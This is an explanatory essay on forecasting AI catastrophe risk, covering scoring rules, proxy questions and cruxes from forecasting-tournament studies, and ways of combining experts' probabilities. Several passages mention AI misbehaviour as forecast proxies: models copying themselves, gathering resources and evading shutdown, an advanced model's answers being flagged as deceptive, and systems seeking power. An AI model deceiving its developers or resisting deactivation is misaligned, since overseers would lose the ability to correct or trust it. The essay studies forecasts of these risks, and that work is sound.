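Skilled forecasters sometimes share a large error about AI. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

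If the organisers had scored this question reciprocally against the superforecasters, a participant who believed 40% would have earned the full prize by reporting 2.3%. Reporting 40% would have put her 37.7 percentage points from the target. On the real outcome, 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36 and 2.3% gets a much worse 0.95, so the reciprocal prize would have gone to the worse forecast. We can tell which forecast was better because the question resolved within three years, but no outcome will let us check forecasts of extinction this way.

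Reciprocal scoring gives a dissenter little reason to explain her view either. The other team can't see her argument, so it can't change the number she has to predict. If she persuades her own teammates, they move away from that number and lose money. She has more reason to explain her view in a self-resolving market, because she profits if she convinces later traders, but she profits just as much if her argument is wrong.

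Organisers can reduce these problems by asking for two numbers, as the XPT did. A participant who writes "my credence is 30%, and I expect the panel to say 2%" can win the prize for predicting the panel without hiding their own view. The organisers can then ask everyone with a large gap between their two numbers to explain it, and pay for explanations separately. Karger and colleagues suggest having outside judges assess explanations for logic, originality and factual accuracy, so that participants can be rewarded for a good argument even if it persuades nobody on their team.

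Organisers can also use more than one panel as the standard. Karger and colleagues describe a project on China that identified four schools of thought and proposed that the best forecasters would be those able to predict what each school would say. For AI, organisers could ask a sceptic to predict safety researchers' median forecast and a safety researcher to predict superforecasters' median, along with each group's answers to several narrower questions. Both could score well without changing their own forecasts. Someone who does badly has probably misunderstood the position they reject, and the organisers would learn this within days.

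In their plan for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues propose "shadowing", in which organisers also ask forecasters to predict the other team's answer to every question that won't resolve for years. Doing the same on short-term questions would let organisers check whether people who predict their peers well also predict events well, and whether the link weakens as resolution dates get further away. Even if the link were strong over five years, extending it to extinction would still be a matter of judgement.

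## Using questions that will resolve as stand-ins

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but forecasters can say in advance what would change their minds. A proxy question will resolve soon, and its answer should change one's credence in a claim that won't. For example, the experiment that removed the villain's cues from AI safety tests was a proxy for the conceptual claim about role-playing. For extinction, most proxies are early signs that AI is becoming dangerous or that people can control it.

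### What coherence requires

Suppose a forecaster puts AI catastrophe at 10%. She gives a 30% chance to a proxy event, perhaps an evaluator reporting by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and says it would raise her credence to 20%. This also settles what she must believe if the event doesn't happen. As in Carlsmith's case, her credence today has to equal the weighted average of her possible later credences:

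$$0.3\times 20\% + 0.7\times x = 10\%,$$

which gives $x = 5.7\%$. Someone who would be more worried after a "yes" but no less worried after a "no" is incoherent.

Her credence has a 30% chance of rising by 10 points and a 70% chance of falling by 4.3 points, so the expected size of the shift is 6 points, with 3 from each case. The two contributions are always equal, because a forecaster who expected to become more worried on balance should already be more worried.

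Coherence also limits how much a proxy can change anyone's credence. If someone gives the catastrophe a 10% chance and the proxy event a 30% chance, the event can't raise their credence in the catastrophe above 33%, because otherwise the two together would be more likely than the catastrophe itself. Someone who starts at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their credence to 1%. Small expected updates from a sceptic are therefore not a sign of stubbornness.

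### Measuring how useful a question is

A shift of 6 points is impossible for a sceptic at 0.1%, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares questions on a logarithmic scale. Its "value of information" measures how much one person would learn. If an answer would move a credence from $p$ to $q$, its value is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

and the value of the question is the average over its two answers, weighted by their probabilities. This is how much the forecaster expects to gain from updating under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The institute then divides by the value of the best possible question, one that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The proxy above has a value of 0.022 out of a possible 0.325, or 6.7% of the maximum. In percentage points it looks much better, because learning the truth would move her by 18 points on average and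 the proxy moves her by a third of that.

"Value of discrimination" measures how far a question would narrow a disagreement. If two people have credences $p$ and $q$, their disagreement is

$$(p-q)\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

The institute compares this with the disagreement it expects after the question resolves, which it calculates using a compromise between the two people's probabilities for a "yes". The question is a convergent crux if its resolution is expected to bring them closer, and a divergent crux if it is expected to drive them apart.

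*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives an example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Since they disagree only about growth, they will agree almost completely about extinction in 2030.

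If Alice and Bob had given the growth the same probability, they couldn't have expected the answer to narrow the gap between their credences, because each would expect their own credence to stay the same on average. Organisers who want a convergent crux therefore need an event to which forecasters assign different probabilities.

### Trees built from interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drew questions that will resolve from experts' own arguments. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewer then asked what they might see by 2030 that would change this number substantially, and what they might see by 2050 and 2070 if the earlier signs had appeared. People who expected faster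 progress chose earlier dates. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, and interviewees revised their probability on the assumption that it appeared. The result is a conditional tree, in which every event splits into a "yes" and a "no" branch and every path ends in a probability.

The experts' signs were often vague. One was that AI would lock many people out of control over their own lives and society would respond inadequately. The researchers turned this into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems preventing 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or cutting 1% of a country's people off from much of their money for a year. They produced 75 questions, some of them unfinished. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped select 13 for closer study. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 experts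 answered random subsets drawn from most of the 13.

The table shows how informative some of these questions were, as an average percentage of the maximum:

| Event, shortened | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the response barely lowers the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
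| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think a pathogen that threatens extinction is feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system exists that is both very capable and, by tests and expert opinion, aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

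Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, and experts about whether anyone had solved alignment. But the samples were very small, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster largely accounts for the second row. This person gave the lockout a 0.5% chance but would have raised their credence in extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this person, the superforecasters' average falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

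For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. The popular questions about whether AI could make a full-length film on request and whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster had no informative value. This is good evidence that popular questions make poor proxies, which isn't surprising, since the sites don't choose them for that purpose. It is weaker evidence for the interviews, because the study didn't test less laborious methods, such as asking the superforecasters to write questions themselves.

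Questions about single events don't make a tree, because several of the events may happen together. The researchers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events: the lockout, the pathogen, the million deaths and the power-seeking system. The seven who answered gave extinction an average probability of 0.94%. By their forecasts, that probability would be about 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and about 0.3 times as high if none did.

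### Twenty-two people look for a crux

The 22 people who barely converged after the XPT took part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence should move them. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

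Sceptical and concerned participants forecast existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the political response to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments.

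As in the XPT, requiring near-total destruction explains only part of the gap. The median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 1% and 32%.

Opponents met in pairs on video calls every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising ones and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. These were among the most informative events by 2030:

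| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two great powers are officially at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

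(Each number is a separate median, so the rows need not be coherent.) For each group, the best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn little from alignment researchers becoming less worried, although the concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters becoming more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is reasonable, but a superforecaster who relies on this question has not yet said what evidence should change any superforecaster's mind.

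The best convergent crux concerned METR, an organisation formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, under assumed names:

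| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe now | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap and a "no" would narrow it. If "yes" has the compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The published figure is 21.48, but it comes from applying the 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points.) This narrowing depends on giving "yes" a lower probability than Yael does, because by Yael's numbers the expected gap stays at 22.7 points.

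Cruxes could have a larger effect in combination, but nobody can add up their separate effects without knowing how the cruxes are related. For example, METR's finding and an AI system that writes and deploys other AI systems would probably occur together. The collaboration didn't ask about combinations of cruxes.

The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if American growth averaged 4% a year, if the government required testing before release, or if AI became a partisan issue, although these are popular subjects of argument.

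### The disagreement after 2030

The groups largely agreed about what AI will eventually be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people and robots to lag behind software, and they thought people might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

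They also agreed more about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included AI causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable for the average person:

| Median probability of such an outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including milder outcomes reduces the ratio to less than five, and also extending the horizon to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from broadening what counts as a disaster, and the rest comes from allowing more time. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle the disagreement about timing if the sceptics are thinking about the 23rd century.

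Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed in what they accepted as evidence. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see actual demonstrations of danger. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the sceptics by default. The project didn't test either explanation, but organisers could do so by asking both groups about an unrelated subject where theory and precedent conflict.

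### What has become of the proxies

Most of the cruxes have a deadline of 2030, so as of December 2026 they can already resolve "yes" but can't resolve "no" for another four years. This matters most for the METR question, since most of its expected narrowing comes from a "no".

One question from the interviews, whether AI would deceive its developers by 2030, has arguably resolved already. McCaslin and colleagues labelled it a "warning shot". It could resolve "yes" in three ways. Two involve an AI system doing something its designers didn't intend, followed by an investigation. The third requires only that a leading lab publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced systems. In September 2024, a month after the study came out, OpenAI reported that an automated monitor had flagged as deceptive about 0.8% of the answers it checked from the new o1-preview model. The superforecasters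 had given the question a 32% chance and said, on average, that a "yes" would roughly triple their credence in extinction. But a forecaster who had imagined a costly incident and an official inquiry had no reason to triple that credence because of a line in a technical report. The third route also depends on labs disclosing the deception they find.

The superforecasters judged that the most informative platform question was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, so the answer is now very likely to be "no", but that will be better evidence of how the company is organised than of how hard the problem is.

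Another question, due to resolve by the end of 2026, is whether AI has become a serious research tool. It resolves yes if two of three things are true: AI has written, without human help, at least three review articles published in good journals; AI has written, also without human help, at least three apps in commercial use; and over 70% of leading mechanical engineers say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI. Somebody would have to run the survey, and people could argue over whether an app counts as written "solely" by AI if a person described what it should do.

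Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave it a 10% chance and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI systems have since solved famous ones. But participants had said in advance that this would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe. If it happened, the concerned group's median forecast would be 20% and the sceptics' would be 0.12%. A sceptic who remains unconcerned is therefore being consistent with that earlier forecast.

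It is too early to say whether people will update as they promised. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again as questions resolve from 2030. In their existing data, most of the superforecasters had rated the same questions twice, about two months apart, first in a minute and then with more thought. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.03. Every superforecaster had first judged the question about deep learning revenue worthless, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the later survey. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, but one person's very high rating of the question about a million deaths probably explains most of that. If people's answers about how an event would affect them change this much within two months, their promises for 2030 are weak evidence of how they will update.

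Two of the superforecasters raised their probability of extinction about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or thinking through the scenarios, may have caused this, and neither explanation requires any proxy to have resolved.

### Technicalities and second thoughts

The METR question also has a loophole. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether evading deactivation means renting servers from several cloud companies, so that copies survive when one is shut down, or breaking into secure computing centres, which the reader thought much harder. James (a pseudonym), a sceptical participant, made the broader point that all three abilities might exist only in a very weak form.

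This affects the forecasts as well as the result. When asked to suppose that the answer is "yes", people who expect AI to be dangerous will picture an alarming case, while sceptics will picture one that only technically counts. They may give very different conditional credences even if they would react identically to the same event. Organisers can ask forecasters for two credences, one supposing that the event only just meets the rules and another supposing that it far exceeds them. For the METR question, they could describe the cloud servers and the break-in as separate events.

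Participants can also reinterpret a result once they know it. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried if METR found dangerous abilities, because it would mean that testing works. Others said they would be more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer. Both interpretations are reasonable, but someone who hasn't written one down in advance can choose whichever suits their existing opinion. The same problem arose with economic growth above 15% a year by 2070, which the concerned group gave a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither.

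A written promise to update has to cover both answers, but the collaboration obtained a promise for only one. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their credence after a "yes", then calculated what their credence after a "no" would have to be for their probabilities to be coherent. Yael never promised to fall to 19.4% after a "no". Since the METR question narrows the gap mainly if the answer is "no", most of its value depends on an update that nobody explicitly agreed to make. Organisers should ask for both numbers and the reasons for them, show people any inconsistency, and let them revise.

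### When the link itself is in dispute

A proxy can resolve clearly and still settle nothing if people disagree about how it bears on the claim. Suppose a second forecaster shares the first one's 10% credence in catastrophe and her 30% forecast for the proxy event, but thinks that a model's behaviour in tests is no evidence of whether AI will ever overpower humanity. Although their forecasts match today, they will disagree once the question resolves, because her credence will rise to 20% if the event happens or fall to 5.7% if it doesn't, while his will stay at 10% either way.

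The collaboration's strongest divergent crux was whether three of the five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Riley, a concerned participant, put that chance at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 points to about 33. A theoretical solution to alignment, approved by experts whom the concerned group would choose, has the same defect, since it would lower that group's median to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

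The two sides may even draw opposite conclusions from the same outcome. If there is no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts in the interview study would on average become more worried, because they imagine a world full of misaligned systems. The superforecasters would become less worried, perhaps because they imagine a world with no AGI at all. Splitting the question into one about whether AGI exists and another about whether it is aligned would remove this ambiguity, but it would not make a sceptic care about tests of alignment.

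If forecasters disagree about whether misbehaviour in tests predicts harm in use, organisers need a proxy for that link. They can ask whether the models that deceive testers most often in 2027 will also cause the most serious incidents among customers in 2028. Both forecasters can give a probability before the results are known. A strong correlation would give the second forecaster a reason to take the METR question more seriously, and no correlation would give the first a reason to discount it. Forecasters would still have to rely on theory to get from incidents among customers to the end of humanity.

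## Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. A funder who needs one number has to combine them, which forecasters call aggregation. The mean of the five answers is 19.2% and the median is 5%. A third rule uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule multiplies all $n$ odds together, takes the $n$th root and turns the result back into a probability $P$:

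$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

This is the geometric mean of odds, or pooled odds for short, and it gives 4.8%. The choice of formula changes the result fourfold, whereas leaving out any one expert changes each result by less than threefold. Something similar happens in real surveys. ESPAI's mean was about three times its median, a larger gap than the twofold difference between the researchers' mean and the mean of the safety leaders at the summit.

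The three rules also react differently when one answer changes:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 19.2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| The 70% becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a million | 19.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| A sixth expert says 0% | 16.0% | 3% | 0% |

A single 0% makes the pooled odds zero, whatever everyone else said. A single 100% makes them infinite, and if the answers include both, the pooled odds are undefined. The organiser can replace the 0% with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which one, and the person who typed 0 could have meant any of several. Replacing it with 1% gives a pooled probability of 3.7%, with 0.01% gives 1.7%, and with one in a million gives 0.8%.

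### What each formula assumes

The mean is right for someone who thinks one of several views is correct but doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%, where you know nothing about the subject or which expert to trust. If you think each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give you a credence of 5.5%. Pooling the odds would give 3.2%.

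Averaging should come at the end of the calculation. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1% a year. The first estimate implies a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 years and the second implies 95%, so someone who trusts both experts equally should put the chance at 48%. Averaging the annual risks first gives 5.05% a year, which implies a 7% chance of surviving 50 years.

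Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the mean has a "procedural" justification, because it gives everyone an equal say, but not an "epistemic" one, because it isn't a good way to combine what people know. The criticism is fair when experts hold different pieces of the evidence, since averaging amounts to assuming that one expert is right and the others have nothing to add. It matters less when the experts hold rival theories of how AI will develop, at most one of which can be true.

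The median protects against typos, jokes and people who answer 50% because they have no idea, since it doesn't depend on how far an answer is from the middle. The five experts' median would still be 5% if the top two had said 6% and 7% instead of 20% and 70%, although a funder would presumably want to spend much less in that case.

Pooled odds fall by about the same factor when one expert's answer drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 as when it drops from 10% to 1%. This is useful if the expert who says 1 in 10,000 has strong evidence, because that answer would barely change the mean. But very small probabilities are unreliable, as the experiment with answer formats showed, and much of that error will carry over into the pooled odds.

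Odds are the natural scale for independent evidence, because each new piece multiplies them. However, pooling the odds involves taking a root, so the result reflects the average strength of the experts' evidence, not the total. The two experts described earlier both started at 5%, then saw separate experiments that took one to 20% and the other to 10%. Together their evidence supports 35%, but pooling their odds gives 14% and averaging their probabilities gives 15%. Dietrich and List therefore distinguish geometric pooling, for people who share the same information, from multiplicative pooling, for people with private information.

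### Pushing the result away from 50%

The usual correction for private information is extremising, which pushes a combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. A common formula raises the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}.$$

With $a = 2.5$, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this can help. First, random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%, since someone whose answer should be 99% can err much further down than up. Second, sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. If many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

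Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 questions from the first year of a forecasting tournament on world events. They divided the forecasters by how expert they said they were on each question, and looked for the power that gave the best Brier score:

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best power | Brier score without extremising | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
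| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These improvements are large, and they fit the explanation, since the median needed less correction than the mean and people who thought they knew more gave less cautious forecasts. But the researchers chose each power using the same questions they measured the improvement on, so these scores are a best case. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also found that extremising helped with pooled odds and forecasts from over 1,300 experts.

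Extremising did less well on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Without it, pooled odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Extremising the pooled odds with a power of 2.5 gave 0.131, and did clearly worse on the logarithmic score. A power of 1.5 did better on recent questions, but once the outcomes are known, one can nearly always find a power that would have helped. Metaculus forecasters had also become less underconfident over the years, which left less for extremising to correct.

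For extinction, nobody can use outcomes to find the best power to raise the pooled odds to, and borrowing one from a forecasting tournament can give absurd results. Raising the five experts' pooled odds to the power of 2.5 lowers the pooled probability from 4.8% to 0.06%, which is below the most sceptical expert's own estimate.

The reason for extremising is also weaker for AI risk. Baron and colleagues' model implies that forecasters who already have all the available information need no correction for caution. People who estimate the risk from AI have mostly read the same few arguments, and the XPT's participants spent four months exchanging theirs.

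Even when the experts have separate evidence, pushing the pooled probability away from 50% may move it in the wrong direction. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 2 would be correct for two experts who started at 50%. For the pair who started at 5%, it lowers the pooled probability from 14% to 2.7%, even though both experiments were alarming. Doubling the distance from 5% in log odds gives the correct 35%.

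Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate the credence that forecasters started from by asking them to predict each other's average answer. Suppose forecasters who say 20% expect the others to average 11%, and those who say 10% expect 7%. If we extend the line through these two points, someone who says 5% would expect 5%, so everyone probably started from 5%. Peker and Wilkening report that this method improved calibration on 910 tasks with known answers, such as whether a state's largest city is its capital. But it assumes that everyone started from the same credence, and people who disagree about AI probably didn't.

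### Giving some answers more weight

Counting everyone equally is also a choice of weights. In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI. Averaging all 117 answers would give the superforecasters as a group about three times as much influence as the experts, just because more of them took part.

Weights can change the result as much as the formula does. If the five experts get weights of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, starting with the most sceptical, the weighted mean is 6.6%. Reversing the weights gives 34.9%. Organisers should therefore choose weights before they see the answers, and publish the unweighted result too.

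Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that weighting experts by track record normally requires data on their past performance. Cooke's seed questions provide such data, but using them to weight forecasts of extinction is justified only if the seed questions are linked to that claim. The link is clearest when the same theory produces both forecasts. Suppose one expert's theory gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and gave a 60% chance to a recent development in AI, while another's gives 1% and gave 20%. If you trusted them equally before, you should now trust the first three times as much as the second, which raises your credence in catastrophe from 5.5% to 7.8%. A better record of forecasting elections would not justify the same change.

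Expertise is harder to use. Baron and colleagues got better scores by giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert, and none to those with the lowest ratings. They could check this against outcomes, which nobody can do for AI risk. Giving more weight to people who have studied the arguments assumes that they tend to be more worried because they know more.

Organisers can also weight forecasters by the coherence of their answers, which can be checked without knowing the outcome. For example, an organiser can ask for the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 and later for the probability of reaching 2100 without one. The two answers should add up to 100%, so someone who says 30% and 80% deserves less weight or a chance to revise. This is a reasonable way to catch carelessness, but it catches few other problems.

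*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) offers another way to weight answers when nobody's past performance is known. The method gives more weight to people whose own answer differs from the one they expect others to give, because they may know something the others don't. On AI risk, it would also give more weight to anyone who holds an eccentric view and realises that it is eccentric.

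### "Dissolving" AI risk

The formula has an especially large effect when the claim has several premises. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to judge six premises adapted from Carlsmith's argument. The questions assumed that somebody invents AGI and covered only catastrophes in which AI is out of control. Bates pooled the odds for each premise and multiplied the results to get 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, or 39.1% among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert.

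Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely we are to be alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Pooling the odds of all 5,000 products gave the headline figure of 1.6%.

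A smaller example shows why so many of the products are low. Suppose there are three premises, and half the respondents give each premise 90% while the other half give each 10%. Random draws produce four possible products:

| Answers drawn | Share of draws | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three high | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two high, one low | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One high, two low | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| Three low | 1/8 | 0.1% |

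High and low answers are equally common, but half of the products are below 1%. A low answer divides the product by ten, and no later answer can raise it again because a probability can't exceed 100%. The mean of the products is 12.5%, while pooling the odds gives 3.2%.

The same two steps account for Bates's results. Averaging the probabilities for each premise, instead of pooling the odds, lowers the product to 9.7%, because several premises had average answers well above 50%, where pooled odds tend to be higher than the mean. The mean of the 5,000 simulated products is also about 9.7%. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising those products by pooled odds instead of their mean.

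Critics objected that a decision-maker who is unsure which world they are in should use the mean. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is then worth 25 cents on average, assuming you could still spend the money. Pooling the odds gives a value of 9 cents, so someone who used that figure would sell the ticket for 10 cents and lose 15 cents on average. Bates's own distribution has the same problem. If there is a 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, already more than 1.6%.

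This objection is correct if the 5,000 products represent worlds we might be in, as Bates describes them. Bates could reply that they are combinations of people's forecasts, and that pooling odds has a good record as a way to combine forecasts. But then the essay can't also conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world, because the spread of the products measures how much people disagree. If all forty-two people said 50%, there would be no spread, even if each was torn between thinking AI almost certainly safe and almost certainly fatal. Treating the spread as a distribution of worlds requires a further argument.

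The objection doesn't undermine Bates's more important point. Bates cares less about the 1.6% figure than about the shape of the distribution, and argues that a funder should plan separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world and spend more on finding out which one we are in. In a high-risk world it might be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit, whereas in a low-risk one governments could treat AI more like natural pandemics. Reporting only an average of 10% obscures the choice between these policies. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000, though its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

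Another weakness of the method is that a few very low answers have a large effect on the result. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% but left answers such as 0.1% unchanged. Removing the most extreme answers to each premise, including the lowest tenth, raises the result from 1.6% to about 7%.

The other weakness, which Bates acknowledges, is that drawing each premise separately breaks any link between one person's answers. Keeping each person's answers together in the example with three premises would raise the mean from 12.5% to 36.5%, just as linking the premises did in the earlier example about controlling AI. The links made less difference to the headline figure, since pooling the odds of each respondent's own product gives about 2.3%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, discuss the general choice between combining opinions on the premises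 first and combining those on each claim directly. Organisers who have everyone's answers can easily combine them both ways and report the difference.

### When to keep the answers apart

A combined number is misleading when the answers form two separate clusters. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The midpoint, about 10%, describes neither group. A funder who has to act can still take a mean, weighted by how likely they think each side is to be right. Someone who trusts the sceptics four times as much as the concerned group would get about 4%. But readers can do this only if the organisers publish both numbers. Organisers can also represent the whole group by a range of probabilities, an approach that *Opinion Pooling* surveys.

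One person can also hold a two-peaked view. Some of Bates's respondents said they couldn't give an accurate answer without describing a distribution. A person who thinks the risk is either about 1% or about 90%, depending on whether a theory is correct, could report both numbers and their credence in the theory.

Organisers shouldn't combine answers from people who interpreted the question differently. Bates found that respondents had different ideas of what "Alignment" meant, and that some had assumed no other existential catastrophe would happen first. If half of a panel takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction and says 5%, and the other half also counts a permanent loss of control and says 30%, the mean of 17.5% isn't an estimate for either interpretation. Organisers should ask respondents how they interpreted the question and combine only answers that share an interpretation.

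Publishing every answer, anonymously if necessary, is better than choosing one summary for all readers. For a large survey, the organisers can chart the whole distribution and report the mean, the median and the share of people above thresholds such as 1%, 10% and 50%. Readers also need the exact wording, the answer format, any weights, and how the organisers treated answers of 0% and 100%. The reasons should appear beside the numbers, especially for the highest and lowest answers. A reader who has good grounds to reject the argument of the expert who said 70% can then leave that answer out and see the mean fall from 19.2% to 6.5%.

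## Checking forecasters against what has happened

A funder choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction would like to know which group has been right before. Neither group has a record on extinction, but both answered other questions in the XPT, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

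### The XPT after three years

The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to do:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
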